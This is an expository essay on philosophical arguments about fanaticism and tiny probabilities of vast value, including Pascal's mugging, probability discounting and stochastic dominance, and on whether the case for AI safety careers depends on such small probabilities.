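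Each cut must reduce the probability by the same proportion. If the cuts could shrink, the probability might fall from 1 to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, and never drop below a half. Wilkinson therefore assumes one fixed proportion by which it is always worth reducing the probability, whatever the payoff and the odds so far. He calls this Minimal Trade-Offs. The assumption is stronger than it sounds because it covers every probability and every payoff, and a critic who dislikes the conclusion may decide that it is false somewhere along the sequence. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting it could seem a minor drawback at this stage of the argument.

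### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the drawback of accepting fanaticism in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and they die that night.

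Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** nearly the same view as fanaticism, under another name.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

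Taking all the devil's offers is reckless, but it is timid to refuse one that multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth. Someone who gives up transitivity can call each offer an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But someone with circular preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the ticket they started with.

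Beckstead and Thomas also give a case against timidity, which may look like the easiest of these options to accept. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could change the machine so that it saves 10,000, except for a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. That seems a clear improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if the fault occurs, and the overall chance of success has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A theory on which no payoff could justify this fall has to reject at least one of the changes, even though each change loses at most one life, in the unlikely event of a fault, and otherwise saves ten times as many.

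Wilkinson accepts recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible. They acknowledge that their arguments could support non-transitivity, but they aren't inclined to accept it. Before he presented the step argument, Beckstead had already seen its conclusion as a problem, treating even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject a moral theory.

The result also matters to people who are unsure about fanaticism. Some philosophers recommend dealing with moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives fanaticism any credence at all must act like a fanatic. Even at 1% credence, a large enough payoff makes the fanatical theory's stakes outweigh everything at stake under the moderate theories. Beckstead and Thomas also mention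 ways of handling moral uncertainty that avoid this.

### Inconsistent or hypersensitive rankings

Wilkinson's other arguments try to show that refusing one of the trades has worse consequences than it first seems. Suppose a moderate holds that no payoff makes a one-in-a-million chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. The moderate must then also decide whether any payoff would make that chance better than a smaller sure good.

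Moderates might allow that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is better than saving one life for certain. Multiply every number of lives by 1,000, and the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of saving a quadrillion lives and saving 1,000 for certain. The odds and the proportions haven't changed, but now the moderate can't say that the gamble is better. Wilkinson thinks rankings shouldn't depend on scale in this way, a principle he calls Scale Independence. He argues that it's reasonable to care less about each extra dollar or apple, but not about each extra unit of moral value, since a unit of value is always worth one unit. But a moderate can agree that the thousandth life matters as much as the first and still be unwilling to gamble with a thousand lives at odds they would accept for one.

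Alternatively, the moderate might say that no payoff with a one-in-a-million chance is better than any sure good, even the relief of one headache. This keeps the ranking the same at every scale but creates a sudden jump. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than any payoff at the higher one, however small. If the jump came near 1 in 1,000, a 0.0999% chance of saving a trillion lives would be no better than a 0.1% chance of curing a headache. The moderate would need to know probabilities with impossible precision to make such choices.

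Moderate theories that cap the value of outcomes make rankings depend on scale, while those that ignore probabilities below a threshold make rankings change abruptly at that threshold. Fanaticism has a similar abrupt change at zero, because an outcome with no chance of happening counts for nothing, while one with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ might decide the ranking. Wilkinson thinks zero differs in kind from any positive number, whereas 0.0999% and 0.1% do not differ in kind. That is true of the numbers, but people can hardly tell a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ from zero.

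### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The Egyptology objection began as a complaint about the view that we should raise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether having a child is good depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. That seems absurd, since nothing anyone does now can change ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson argues that moderate theories of risk have a similar problem. As an invented example, suppose someone scores a world containing x units of value as x/(x + 1,000). The score rises with x but never reaches 1, so no payoff can make up for very long odds. This person can add 100 units for certain or take a 5% chance of adding a billion. If the past contained no value, the sure gain scores about 0.091 and the gamble 0.05, so the sure gain is better. If ancient Egypt contributed 9,000 units, the sure gain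 scores 0.901 and the gamble 0.905, so the gamble is better. This person would therefore need to know how much value ancient Egypt contained in order to choose.

A moderate can avoid this by accepting what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount to every outcome never changes a ranking. What happened in Egypt then makes no difference to the ranking, but Wilkinson shows that uncertainty about what happened there can still change it.

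The proof relies on Stochastic Dominance, a principle very few people would deny. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose someone counts the past as part of the world's total value but is extremely unsure how much value it contained. Saving one life for certain raises the total by one life, which barely changes the chance of reaching any particular total when the uncertainty covers millions of lives. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast payoff can add more to the chance of reaching every total. If so, the gamble is better by Stochastic Dominance, even for someone who denies that it would be better if the past were known.

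This happens only with some kinds of uncertainty. Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails, so very extreme values remain fairly likely. In the example of one life against a one-in-a-million chance, the distribution is wide enough if half the probability lies at least a million lives away from the central estimate. An ordinary bell curve wouldn't work, because its tails thin out too quickly.

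The Indology objection adds the possibility of research. It uses the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, and historians know less about it than about ancient Egypt. Suppose a moderate has the right kind of uncertainty about how much value the civilisation contained, and could remove that uncertainty through many years of study. Before the research, the moderate has to judge the gamble better than the sure good. Whatever value they then found would add the same fixed amount to both options, and they would conclude that the gamble is no better. They know in advance that they would reach this conclusion, but they can't adopt it until they have done the research. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, and far harder to accept than fanaticism.

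How often this happens depends on what people are uncertain about. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets in the universe has roughly the right shape, and estimates that it is wide enough to favor many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better, and probably some with much longer odds. A moderate who accepts Stochastic Dominance would then have to take many gambles that look fanatical, so for odds in that range it would often make little practical difference whether fanaticism is true.

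However, fanatics can end up in a position much like the moderate's. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible result adds one life to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of lives will prefer this gamble to saving any finite number of lives for certain. But every possible result is finite, so whatever they get, they would rather swap it for another play, and they know this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to similar conflicts with very plausible principles even without expected value theory. Wilkinson's objection is a good reason to think moderation has a drawback,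 but a weaker reason to prefer fanaticism. Barrett defends moderation against this whole family of arguments.

### How Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection

The gambles that longtermists recommend can closely resemble Dyson's. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, and agree that saving the thousand seems at least permissible.

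They are much more tentative than Wilkinson. They think research on non-fanatical theories is still too "embryonic" for anyone to settle confidently whether the fanaticism objection succeeds. Their first reply to the objection relies on early results, including Beckstead and Thomas's, which suggest that avoiding fanaticism "might come at too high a price". They also suspect that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. They "tentatively conclude" that the objection doesn't undermine strong longtermism, which is a weaker claim than that any probability, however small, can justify a large sacrifice.

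Their other reply is that longtermists may not need fanaticism at all. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt because of it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that spending $1 billion carefully would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is ten times the risk of death on those trips. They conclude that the probabilities might not be small enough for a plausible non-fanatical theory to reject the spending, at least when society as a whole is deciding.

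They are less sure about individuals. If $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, they write, a philanthropist who gives $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. That should be one in 100 billion; their figure would be right if the total were $1 billion. They doubt that we base any ordinary decisions we regard as non-fanatical on odds this small. The nearest example they find is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they admit that this may not be why people wear one.

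Greaves and MacAskill's defence for society doesn't obviously cover a single donor. *In Defense of Timidity*, a paper that argues for ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, emphasises this point. It cites an estimate that a $4,000 donation has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years, and concludes that individuals have no duty to put the far future first, although societies may have one. This is a fair point about individuals, but the paper goes too far in claiming that Greaves and MacAskill unequivocally acknowledge that longtermism depends on recklessness. In the passage it quotes, they say only that a non-fanatical theory might defeat their argument, and they go on to offer a defence that doesn't require recklessness.

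The comparison with helmets is also weak because, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out, wearing a helmet requires almost no sacrifice, whereas fanaticism is about how much someone should give up. At Greaves and MacAskill's own rate of 0.025 lives per $100, $1 billion spent on the best present-day charities would save about 250,000 people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people alive today saves 80,000 in expectation. On that lower bound, spending the money on AI is better only if future generations count for a great deal. Someone who always wears a helmet could still hesitate to let 250,000 people die for a 1 in 100,000 chance.

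Greaves and MacAskill's argument also appears in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, and their treatment of fanaticism seems to have changed very little. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which responds to the 2025 version, quotes almost the same description of fanaticism as the working paper's and reports the same tentative defence. The 2025 version also keeps the examples of helmets and seat belts and the 1 in 100,000 estimate for $1 billion. The essay criticises the rest of the volume for paying relatively little attention to the problem. By then Wilkinson had published a full defence of fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas had published their paradox, but Greaves and MacAskill's willingness to accept fanaticism apparently hadn't changed.

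### Refusing to pay the mugger

Wilkinson doesn't think that someone who accepts fanaticism has to hand over their wallet to anyone who promises enough in return. When a reader asked about Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging, he replied that he would accept a moral version of the wager, in which the payoff goes to the world and not just to the person betting. When only one's own life is at stake, he finds it at least somewhat plausible to put a limit on how good things can get.

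Wilkinson thinks the mugging is avoidable for a different reason: it involves another agent who is trying to exploit the victim. A mugger chooses victims and promises according to what will work, whereas the odds of natural events don't depend on who is willing to gamble. A person known to pay will attract more muggers, so a policy of refusing may be better even if paying looks better each time. Wilkinson suspects that a richer decision rule for dealing with other agents would let someone maximise expected value without paying, but he described this as speculation and had no concrete proposal. He also admitted that he gives some probability to a mugger's moral threats being real, so for now the problem applies to him too.

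Kaczmarek gives a more developed answer in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, using his case of the warlord who will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. He calls the warlord's offer a moonshot and stipulates that it has the same expected value as a mugger's promise to save a quadrillion people by magic. The moonshot deserves an ordinary calculation because it relies on something we know can happen, but we would have to abandon our best understanding of the world if the mugger were telling the truth. Kaczmarek argues that a rational person, whether or not they are a fanatic, may ignore outcomes that would require us to do that.

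His test therefore depends mainly on how well an outcome fits what we believe, and only partly on its probability. Ten heads in a row is unlikely (1 in 1,024) but not strange. If invisible goblins pulled objects to the ground, most of daily life would be the same, but we would be wrong about the laws of nature.

Strangeness alone isn't a safe test, though, because physicists disagree about those laws. Suppose a machine in someone's garage would destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is true. If both theories are equally likely, it would be reckless to turn the machine on, however outlandish its effect would be under the rival theory. Kaczmarek therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if the theories that allow it have a tiny combined probability. The mugger's magic is outlandish in this sense, but the machine's effect isn't.

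The principle permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require them to. It stops the mugger from winning by promising more, because there is a limit to what one person could do in the world as we understand it, and any promise beyond that limit has to rely on something outlandish. It doesn't protect anyone from ordinary lies, since the warlord might dump the medicine in the ocean whatever the weather.

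Kaczmarek's principle also conflicts with part of Wilkinson's case for fanaticism. Wilkinson supports Stochastic Dominance partly because only the value of a gamble's outcomes and their probabilities should affect how good it is. Kaczmarek's principle can treat two gambles differently even if they match on both. The two views are compatible if the principle is only about what a person may do. Paying the mugger could then be the better gamble, as fanaticism implies for a large enough promise, and a rational person could still refuse it. But a rational person might then also be permitted to refuse Dyson's Wager, if we barely believe the theories on which positronium computers could run forever.

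By this test, a donation with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is closer to the moonshot than to the mugging, at least for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is a real possibility. That donor can imagine the money helping without changing their view of the world, though they might have to change it to imagine some of the very large futures whose value longtermists multiply by that chance.

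## Philosophers who set a limit on small probabilities

Yudkowsky gave his cut-offs for small probabilities in passing and never turned them into a rule for ranking gambles. Critics of fanaticism need such a rule to answer Wilkinson, who argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism leads to worse judgments elsewhere. Some philosophers limit how much a payoff can count, and others ignore probabilities below a threshold. Another approach is to start from a much weaker principle and work out how often it still requires people to follow expected value.

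Barrett gives a practical reason for wanting a limit. With modest further assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any certain finite good, and nobody can completely rule out infinite value. A fanatic should therefore spend their life looking for acts that make infinite value very slightly more likely.

### Capping value

A cap on value removes the enormous payoffs that fanaticism depends on. Suppose a world containing x happy lives scores 1 − 2^(−x/1,000,000). Each extra million lives closes half the remaining gap to 1, so no world scores more than 1. Adding 1,000 lives for certain to an empty world scores about 0.0007. A gamble that adds nothing if it fails has an expected score no higher than its probability of success, so at odds worse than about 1 in 1,400, no payoff is large enough to beat the certain 1,000 lives.

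Capping the value of lives seems arbitrary, especially for lives of suffering, so a defender of caps might limit only the weight lives get in decisions. Barrett thinks neither kind of cap identifies what is wrong with fanaticism, because both also affect gambles that will probably succeed. By the formula above, 4 million lives for certain score 0.94, which ranks them above a 90% chance of a billion billion billion lives. With a higher cap, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

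A cap can even favor a tiny chance of a small benefit over a near-certain enormous one. In another of his cases, you are almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are alone in it. You can choose an act that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big, or one that adds a single life if you are alone. The formula gives the big world a value already so close to 1 that the 10⁶⁰ lives add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ to it. Under the formula, you should therefore choose the act that adds a single life if you are alone.

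### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Probability discounting is a decision rule that ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a set threshold. The simplest version fails because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. For example, every outcome falls below the threshold if its description includes where each raindrop lands tomorrow.

Tail discounting avoids this by applying the threshold to levels of value. It drops any value v if the probability of getting at least v, or the probability of getting at most v, is below the threshold ε. It then takes the expected value of what remains. Barrett applies it to a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, but tail discounting with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ gives it no value.

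Philosophers have proposed very different thresholds. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet 1 in 144,768, based on everyday risks that people ignore. Bradley Monton, who defended probability discounting in a 2019 paper, suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. With that threshold, the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected value is otherwise infinite, is worth about 50 lives (Barrett puts it at roughly 46).

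However, tail discounting can still favor a donation that is almost certain to achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the donor does, and the research raises this chance from 1% to 1% plus 10⁻¹⁸. The total chance of such a good outcome is far above the threshold, so the outcome is not discounted, and under the rule the donor should fund the research.

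Barrett prefers a version called difference-making discounting, which first subtracts whatever would have happened anyway. The threshold then applies to the probability that the donor makes an enormous difference. That probability is still 10⁻¹⁸, so the donor should save the 1,000 people.

### Barrett's replies to the arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, argued that a series of small, reasonable trades leads from a sure good to a tiny chance of an enormous one. Barrett accepts each trade as long as the probabilities before and after it are both large enough to count. A trade can fail when it lowers the probability from just large enough to negligible, and he thinks the boundary between the two is vague. No single small reduction seems to make a probability negligible, though 10⁻²⁷ clearly is. Similarly, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop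 it being a heap, though removing enough of them does.

This explains why each trade looks acceptable even though the end result doesn't. It also answers the complaint that an exact threshold would be arbitrary, since Barrett also finds Condorcet's figure of exactly 1 in 144,768 ridiculous. But people near the boundary still have to choose, and knowing that it is vague doesn't help them decide.

Another argument for fanaticism combines stochastic dominance with the principle that things we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, shouldn't change how we rank our options. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to produce at least any given amount of value, and more likely for some amount. Moderates must sometimes either pass up a dominant option or let things they can't affect change their ranking.

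Barrett uses a result by Jeffrey Sanford Russell to reply that fanatics can't do both either if value has no upper limit. In the example, a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. A Leftie ticket saves 2 lives if the pointer lands left. If the pointer lands right, someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and the ticket saves 4 lives if that takes one toss, 8 if it takes two, and so on. A Rightie ticket uses the same pointer and coin but swaps left and right. The tickets are equally good because they have the same chance of saving any given number of lives. Suppose the world already holds a Leftie ticket, and you can add another Leftie or a Rightie.

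| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by Leftie and Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Lives saved by Leftie and Rightie | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 |

The pattern continues forever, and adding the Rightie is always better by two lives. So the ticket that already exists, which you can't affect, makes one of two equally good tickets better to add than the other.

Fanatics might answer that they violate the principle only when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. Barrett thinks this answer gives up the reason for the principle. If ancient Egypt is irrelevant because we can't affect it, it should be irrelevant however many possibilities it contained. This is a fair reply, but tail discounting violates the principle in finite cases too, as the 1% example showed. Someone who wants as few violations as possible could still side with the fanatics.

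Difference-making discounting respects the principle in the form that Barrett thinks matters, because it sets aside whatever would have happened anyway. But it sometimes favors an option that another one stochastically dominates, which he calls its "dirty secret". Suppose the world will contain 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives, each with a probability of 20%, and that 20% is small enough to ignore. You can add one life for certain, or add 1,000 lives only if there would otherwise have been none. The sure option leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives, at 20% each. The gamble leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000, also at 20% each, so it dominates. The rule still favors the sure option, because the gamble has only a 20% chance of making a difference.

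Moderates can also lose money by changing their minds. In one of Barrett's examples, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are winners. If they are, Safe contains $1,000 and Risky is equally likely to contain $1 million or nothing. If they aren't, Safe contains $10 and Risky $20. Someone who ignores chances of 5% or less values Safe at $109 and Risky at $20, so they will pay a little to get Safe instead of Risky. Once they learn whether the boxes are winners, they prefer Risky either way and will pay to switch, although they could have had it for free at the start.

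He responds that fanatics do worse. They will pay a small amount to swap one St Petersburg gamble for a slightly better one, and once they see its result, they will pay any finite sum to get the original back. He concludes that either moderates do better or the two sides tie. A tie seems more accurate, because although a fanatic can lose more, only someone who can offer unlimited prizes could cause that loss, while anyone with two boxes could exploit a moderate.

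Difference-making discounters can also lose money through a series of trades. With the same 5% threshold, someone who is certain to receive $1 million will give up a 5% chance of it for $50, and then another 5% for another $50. They have now lost a 10% chance, which is too large to ignore, so they will pay to get the certain million back. Barrett admits that a vague threshold doesn't prevent this loss.

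Barrett defends moderation in general and leans towards difference-making discounting, but he hasn't compared it systematically with tail discounting and allows that some readers may prefer a cap. He also concedes that no theory of this kind satisfies every principle we would like. His defence still shows that the arguments for fanaticism don't force anyone to accept it. It doesn't establish where the limit lies, so he relies on intuitions about which probabilities are clearly negligible.

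### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Difference-making discounting sometimes violates stochastic dominance, which Tarsney (2019) proposes as a complete decision theory in *Exceeding Expectations*. He holds that an option is permissible unless another available option stochastically dominates it. If one ticket pays $1 when a coin lands heads and another pays $2 when it lands tails, his rule requires choosing the second, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

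Taken alone, the rule seems far too weak, because it permits someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But it becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value of the world and have the kind of wide uncertainty about it that Wilkinson's proof relied on. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, because it concerns value that our choice doesn't affect, such as how many beings live in other galaxies and how well their lives go.

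If we look only at the lives at stake, a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. But the total value of the world also depends on the background, meaning everything the gamble doesn't affect. For any target total, measured in lives, success lifts the world to the target if the background would have fallen short by up to two lives, and failure drops it below the target if the background would have exceeded it by less than one life. When nearby totals are about equally likely, the background is about twice as likely to fall in the two-life range as in the one-life range. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching any given target, so it dominates doing nothing.

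This works if the uncertainty is wide enough and its tails don't thin out too fast. Tarsney calculates the effect for someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range 1,000 lives wide, which is very modest uncertainty about a whole universe. Each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favors the gamble if the chance of success is above | Stochastic dominance requires the gamble if the chance of success is above |
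|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules give almost the same result for the ordinary gamble, but for the longer shot, the chance of success has to be about twelve times higher before taking the gamble is required.

The same reasoning produces a limit for extreme long shots. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and the other has a probability p of saving an astronomical number. W is the width, in lives, of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. Saving one life raises the chance of reaching some targets by roughly 1/W, because that is about how likely the background is to fall just short of them. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than p. If p is well below 1/W, the sure option is more likely to reach some targets, so the long shot doesn't dominate it, however many lives it could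 save.

Tarsney thinks W should be at least a billion lives, which makes the limit about one in a billion or lower. In the table, W is a billion lives and the prize is 10⁵² lives, Bostrom's estimate of how many a future civilisation could support.

| Probability of success | Expected lives saved | Must you choose it over saving one life for certain? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁴⁶ | Yes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁴³ | Borderline |
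| 10⁻³⁰ | 10²² | No, either choice is permissible |

This limit is better justified than a threshold based on intuition, because it follows from a principle that nearly everyone accepts. It also depends on the alternative, and rises to about one in a million if the sure option saves 1,000 lives. But the theory doesn't forbid gambles with probabilities below the limit, so a fanatic may still take them.

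The line is also less secure than the table suggests. Tarsney treats a billion lives as a conservative figure for W, and notes that the universe must be much larger than the part we can observe, with no known upper limit on its size. For someone whose uncertainty spans more than 10³⁰ lives, the line for saving one life would be below 10⁻³⁰, and the choice in the last row would no longer be open. Tarsney also says little about an infinite universe, though he admits it is a serious possibility. His argument has much less force for someone who, like Barrett, would judge an act only by the difference it makes.

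### Why a complete ban leads in circles

The two philosophers disagree directly on that last point. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we should care about how well things turn out, and that the difference we make matters only as part of that. He points out that our actions rarely raise the chance of success from zero to a tiny probability. A voter's candidate, for example, already has a fair chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Anyone who objects to giving up a sure good for a tiny probability should presumably also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in a substantial probability.

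The example of the donor with the 1% chance showed that tail discounting doesn't capture that objection, and an ordinary cap doesn't either. Suppose the future will be vast unless a one-in-a-million disaster leaves the world empty. Under the invented formula, adding 1,000 lives for certain is then worth less than cutting the risk of disaster by one in a billion, because the extra lives barely change the score of a world that is already vast.

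Tarsney proves that no rule can fully satisfy the objection without giving up something very hard to deny. Suppose someone always prefers gaining ten lives for certain to avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss, however large. A wheel has 1,000 equally likely numbers, and each leads to a world with some number of lives in it. This person counts it as an improvement to add ten lives to every world and take 10,000 away from world 1. They also count it as an improvement to then add ten lives to every world and take 10,000 from world 2, and so on around the wheel. After 1,000 of these improvements, every world has gained 10,000 lives and lost 10,000, so all of them are the same as at the start.

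Someone who wants a complete ban must accept this circle of preferences unless they deny that getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, or that every outcome could be improved. If the threshold is very low, the circle can be very long, which makes it less likely to matter in practice, but accepting it is still a serious drawback.

This result counts against requiring people to refuse long shots, but it doesn't show that they must accept them. Tarsney's short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends a position in between. Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. In practice, on this view, a minimal principle of rationality very often requires people to rank options by expected value, even when the probabilities seem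 small, but leaves them free to choose whether to do so in sufficiently extreme cases.

### Where Yudkowsky's line would fall

Yudkowsky was willing to drop a one-time chance of 0.1% and to act on one of 7%, so his threshold would fall between them. Even the lowest reading, 1 in 1,000, is ten times Buffon's threshold and two trillion times Monton's. As a general rule, it would have odd results. Someone who ignored chances of 1 in 1,000 would save one person for certain rather than take that chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, even though taking it would save 8 million people in expectation.

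None of the theories gives much support to a line at 1 in 1,000. A vague threshold might explain why his figures vary, but Barrett's case for discounting depends on probabilities that are clearly negligible, and 1 in 1,000 isn't. A cap on value could put the line at 1 in 1,000 for a single life if every 700 lives saved closed half the remaining gap to the cap. But then saving 2,400 people for certain would be better than a 90% chance of saving everyone. On Tarsney's theory, with W at a billion lives, the line would rise to 1 in 1,000 only if the sure alternative saved about a million people.

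Tail discounting also ignores both improbable disasters and successes, so a single threshold can't explain why Yudkowsky turns down long projects with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success but sometimes avoids dangers that are just as unlikely.

His own reasons are that better odds are available elsewhere and that long shots rest on unreliable numbers and plans. These are good reasons not to devote a career to a 1 in 2,000 chance, but they depend on the circumstances and don't support a general limit on small probabilities.

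Yudkowsky's position on Pascal's mugger is easier to defend. He gave the mugger's threat a probability far below even Monton's threshold, so he could refuse to pay without insisting on a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

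## Which probabilities are small in the case for AI risk work

Applying a limit on small probabilities to AI risk work requires first choosing which probability to test. It could be the baseline risk of catastrophe, the probability that a person or group prevents it, or the probability that a vast future would follow. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines an objection to longtermism based on each. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities might think that a catastrophe is too unlikely to count, or that any donor's chance of preventing one is too small to count. They might also think that the future is too small to matter much once they leave out unlikely developments such as space settlement and digital minds.

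### Baseline risk

The claim that catastrophe is too unlikely to count is the easiest to answer. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, and a deliberately cautious 1 in 1,000 from Greaves and MacAskill. Both figures are well above the thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and Monton proposed. A critic can make any risk look small by measuring it over a shorter period. *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. But this is a defect in the simplest version of probability discounting, not a reason to think the danger is remote.

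Under tail discounting, the baseline risk might not need to be high. The rule excludes only the very best and very worst outcomes, and Kosonen argues that extinction in the near future is probably neither. The future could contain more suffering than happiness, which would be worse than extinction, or it could go well, which would be better. If both possibilities are likely enough to count, extinction falls between them and is included, however improbable it is.

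Even when the baseline risk is high, an argument for reducing it can be Pascalian if the chance of making a difference is tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

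Nobody should find that answer convincing. The baseline risk is as high as the stranger says, but the chance that your wallet changes the result is still minute. Thornley concludes that defenders of AI safety work have to argue that the person doing it has a high enough chance of averting catastrophe.

The baseline risk only sets an upper limit on that chance, since nobody can cut a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points. How close anyone can get to the limit depends on how hard the problem is. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, considered four possibilities open: the safety problem might not exist, might be fairly easy, might be almost impossible, or might be a close call that depends on how hard people work and how early they start. Extra effort matters most in the last case. Someone who puts the risk at 99% may well think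 the problem is almost impossible, so a very high estimate of the risk can go with a low chance of reducing it.

Thornley still thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference is "high, or at least high enough". The reasons given are that the situation is unsettled and that readers are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, whom they could influence through other people. This shows how a person could make a difference but not how likely they are to succeed, and Thornley says only that the chance is far better than one in a bajillion.

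One reader replied that people who appeal to a high p(doom) are usually discussing what governments should do. On this account, their opponents already accept that strong government action would reduce the risk, but suspect it would be an expensive response to a remote possibility, because they have heard much more about the stakes than about why a catastrophe is likely. A high baseline risk would show that the possibility isn't remote. The exchange ended in near agreement. The argument about governments can leave unstated its premise that they could avert a likely catastrophe, because that is uncontroversial enough, but the argument about a career can't do the same with its premise that one person could avert it.

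Another reply changed the story so that you can perform a huge number of acts like handing over the wallet, which together are certain to make the coin land heads. If you refuse each one because its chance of mattering is tiny, everyone goes to hell, even though performing them all would have been well worth it. The reader thought a worry about Pascal's mugging was simply "dumb" if it led to this result. But a real person can perform only a few of these acts, and the reader granted that humanity assigning one more worker to AI safety is somewhat different from an individual deciding to take the job.

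### One person's chance of making a difference

Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. If they contribute equally, each cuts it by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. Each career therefore saves 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation, as the invented $1 million grant does. The 10,000 careers together have a 99% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

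*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post that calls a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe a "microdoom", gives higher figures. It uses three simple models:

| Main assumptions | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|
| A workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and each new worker adds less than the last | 49 |
| Growing from 350 to 10,000 workers cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, and each new worker adds the same amount | 10 |
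| The existing 350 workers cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median worker, 286 on average |

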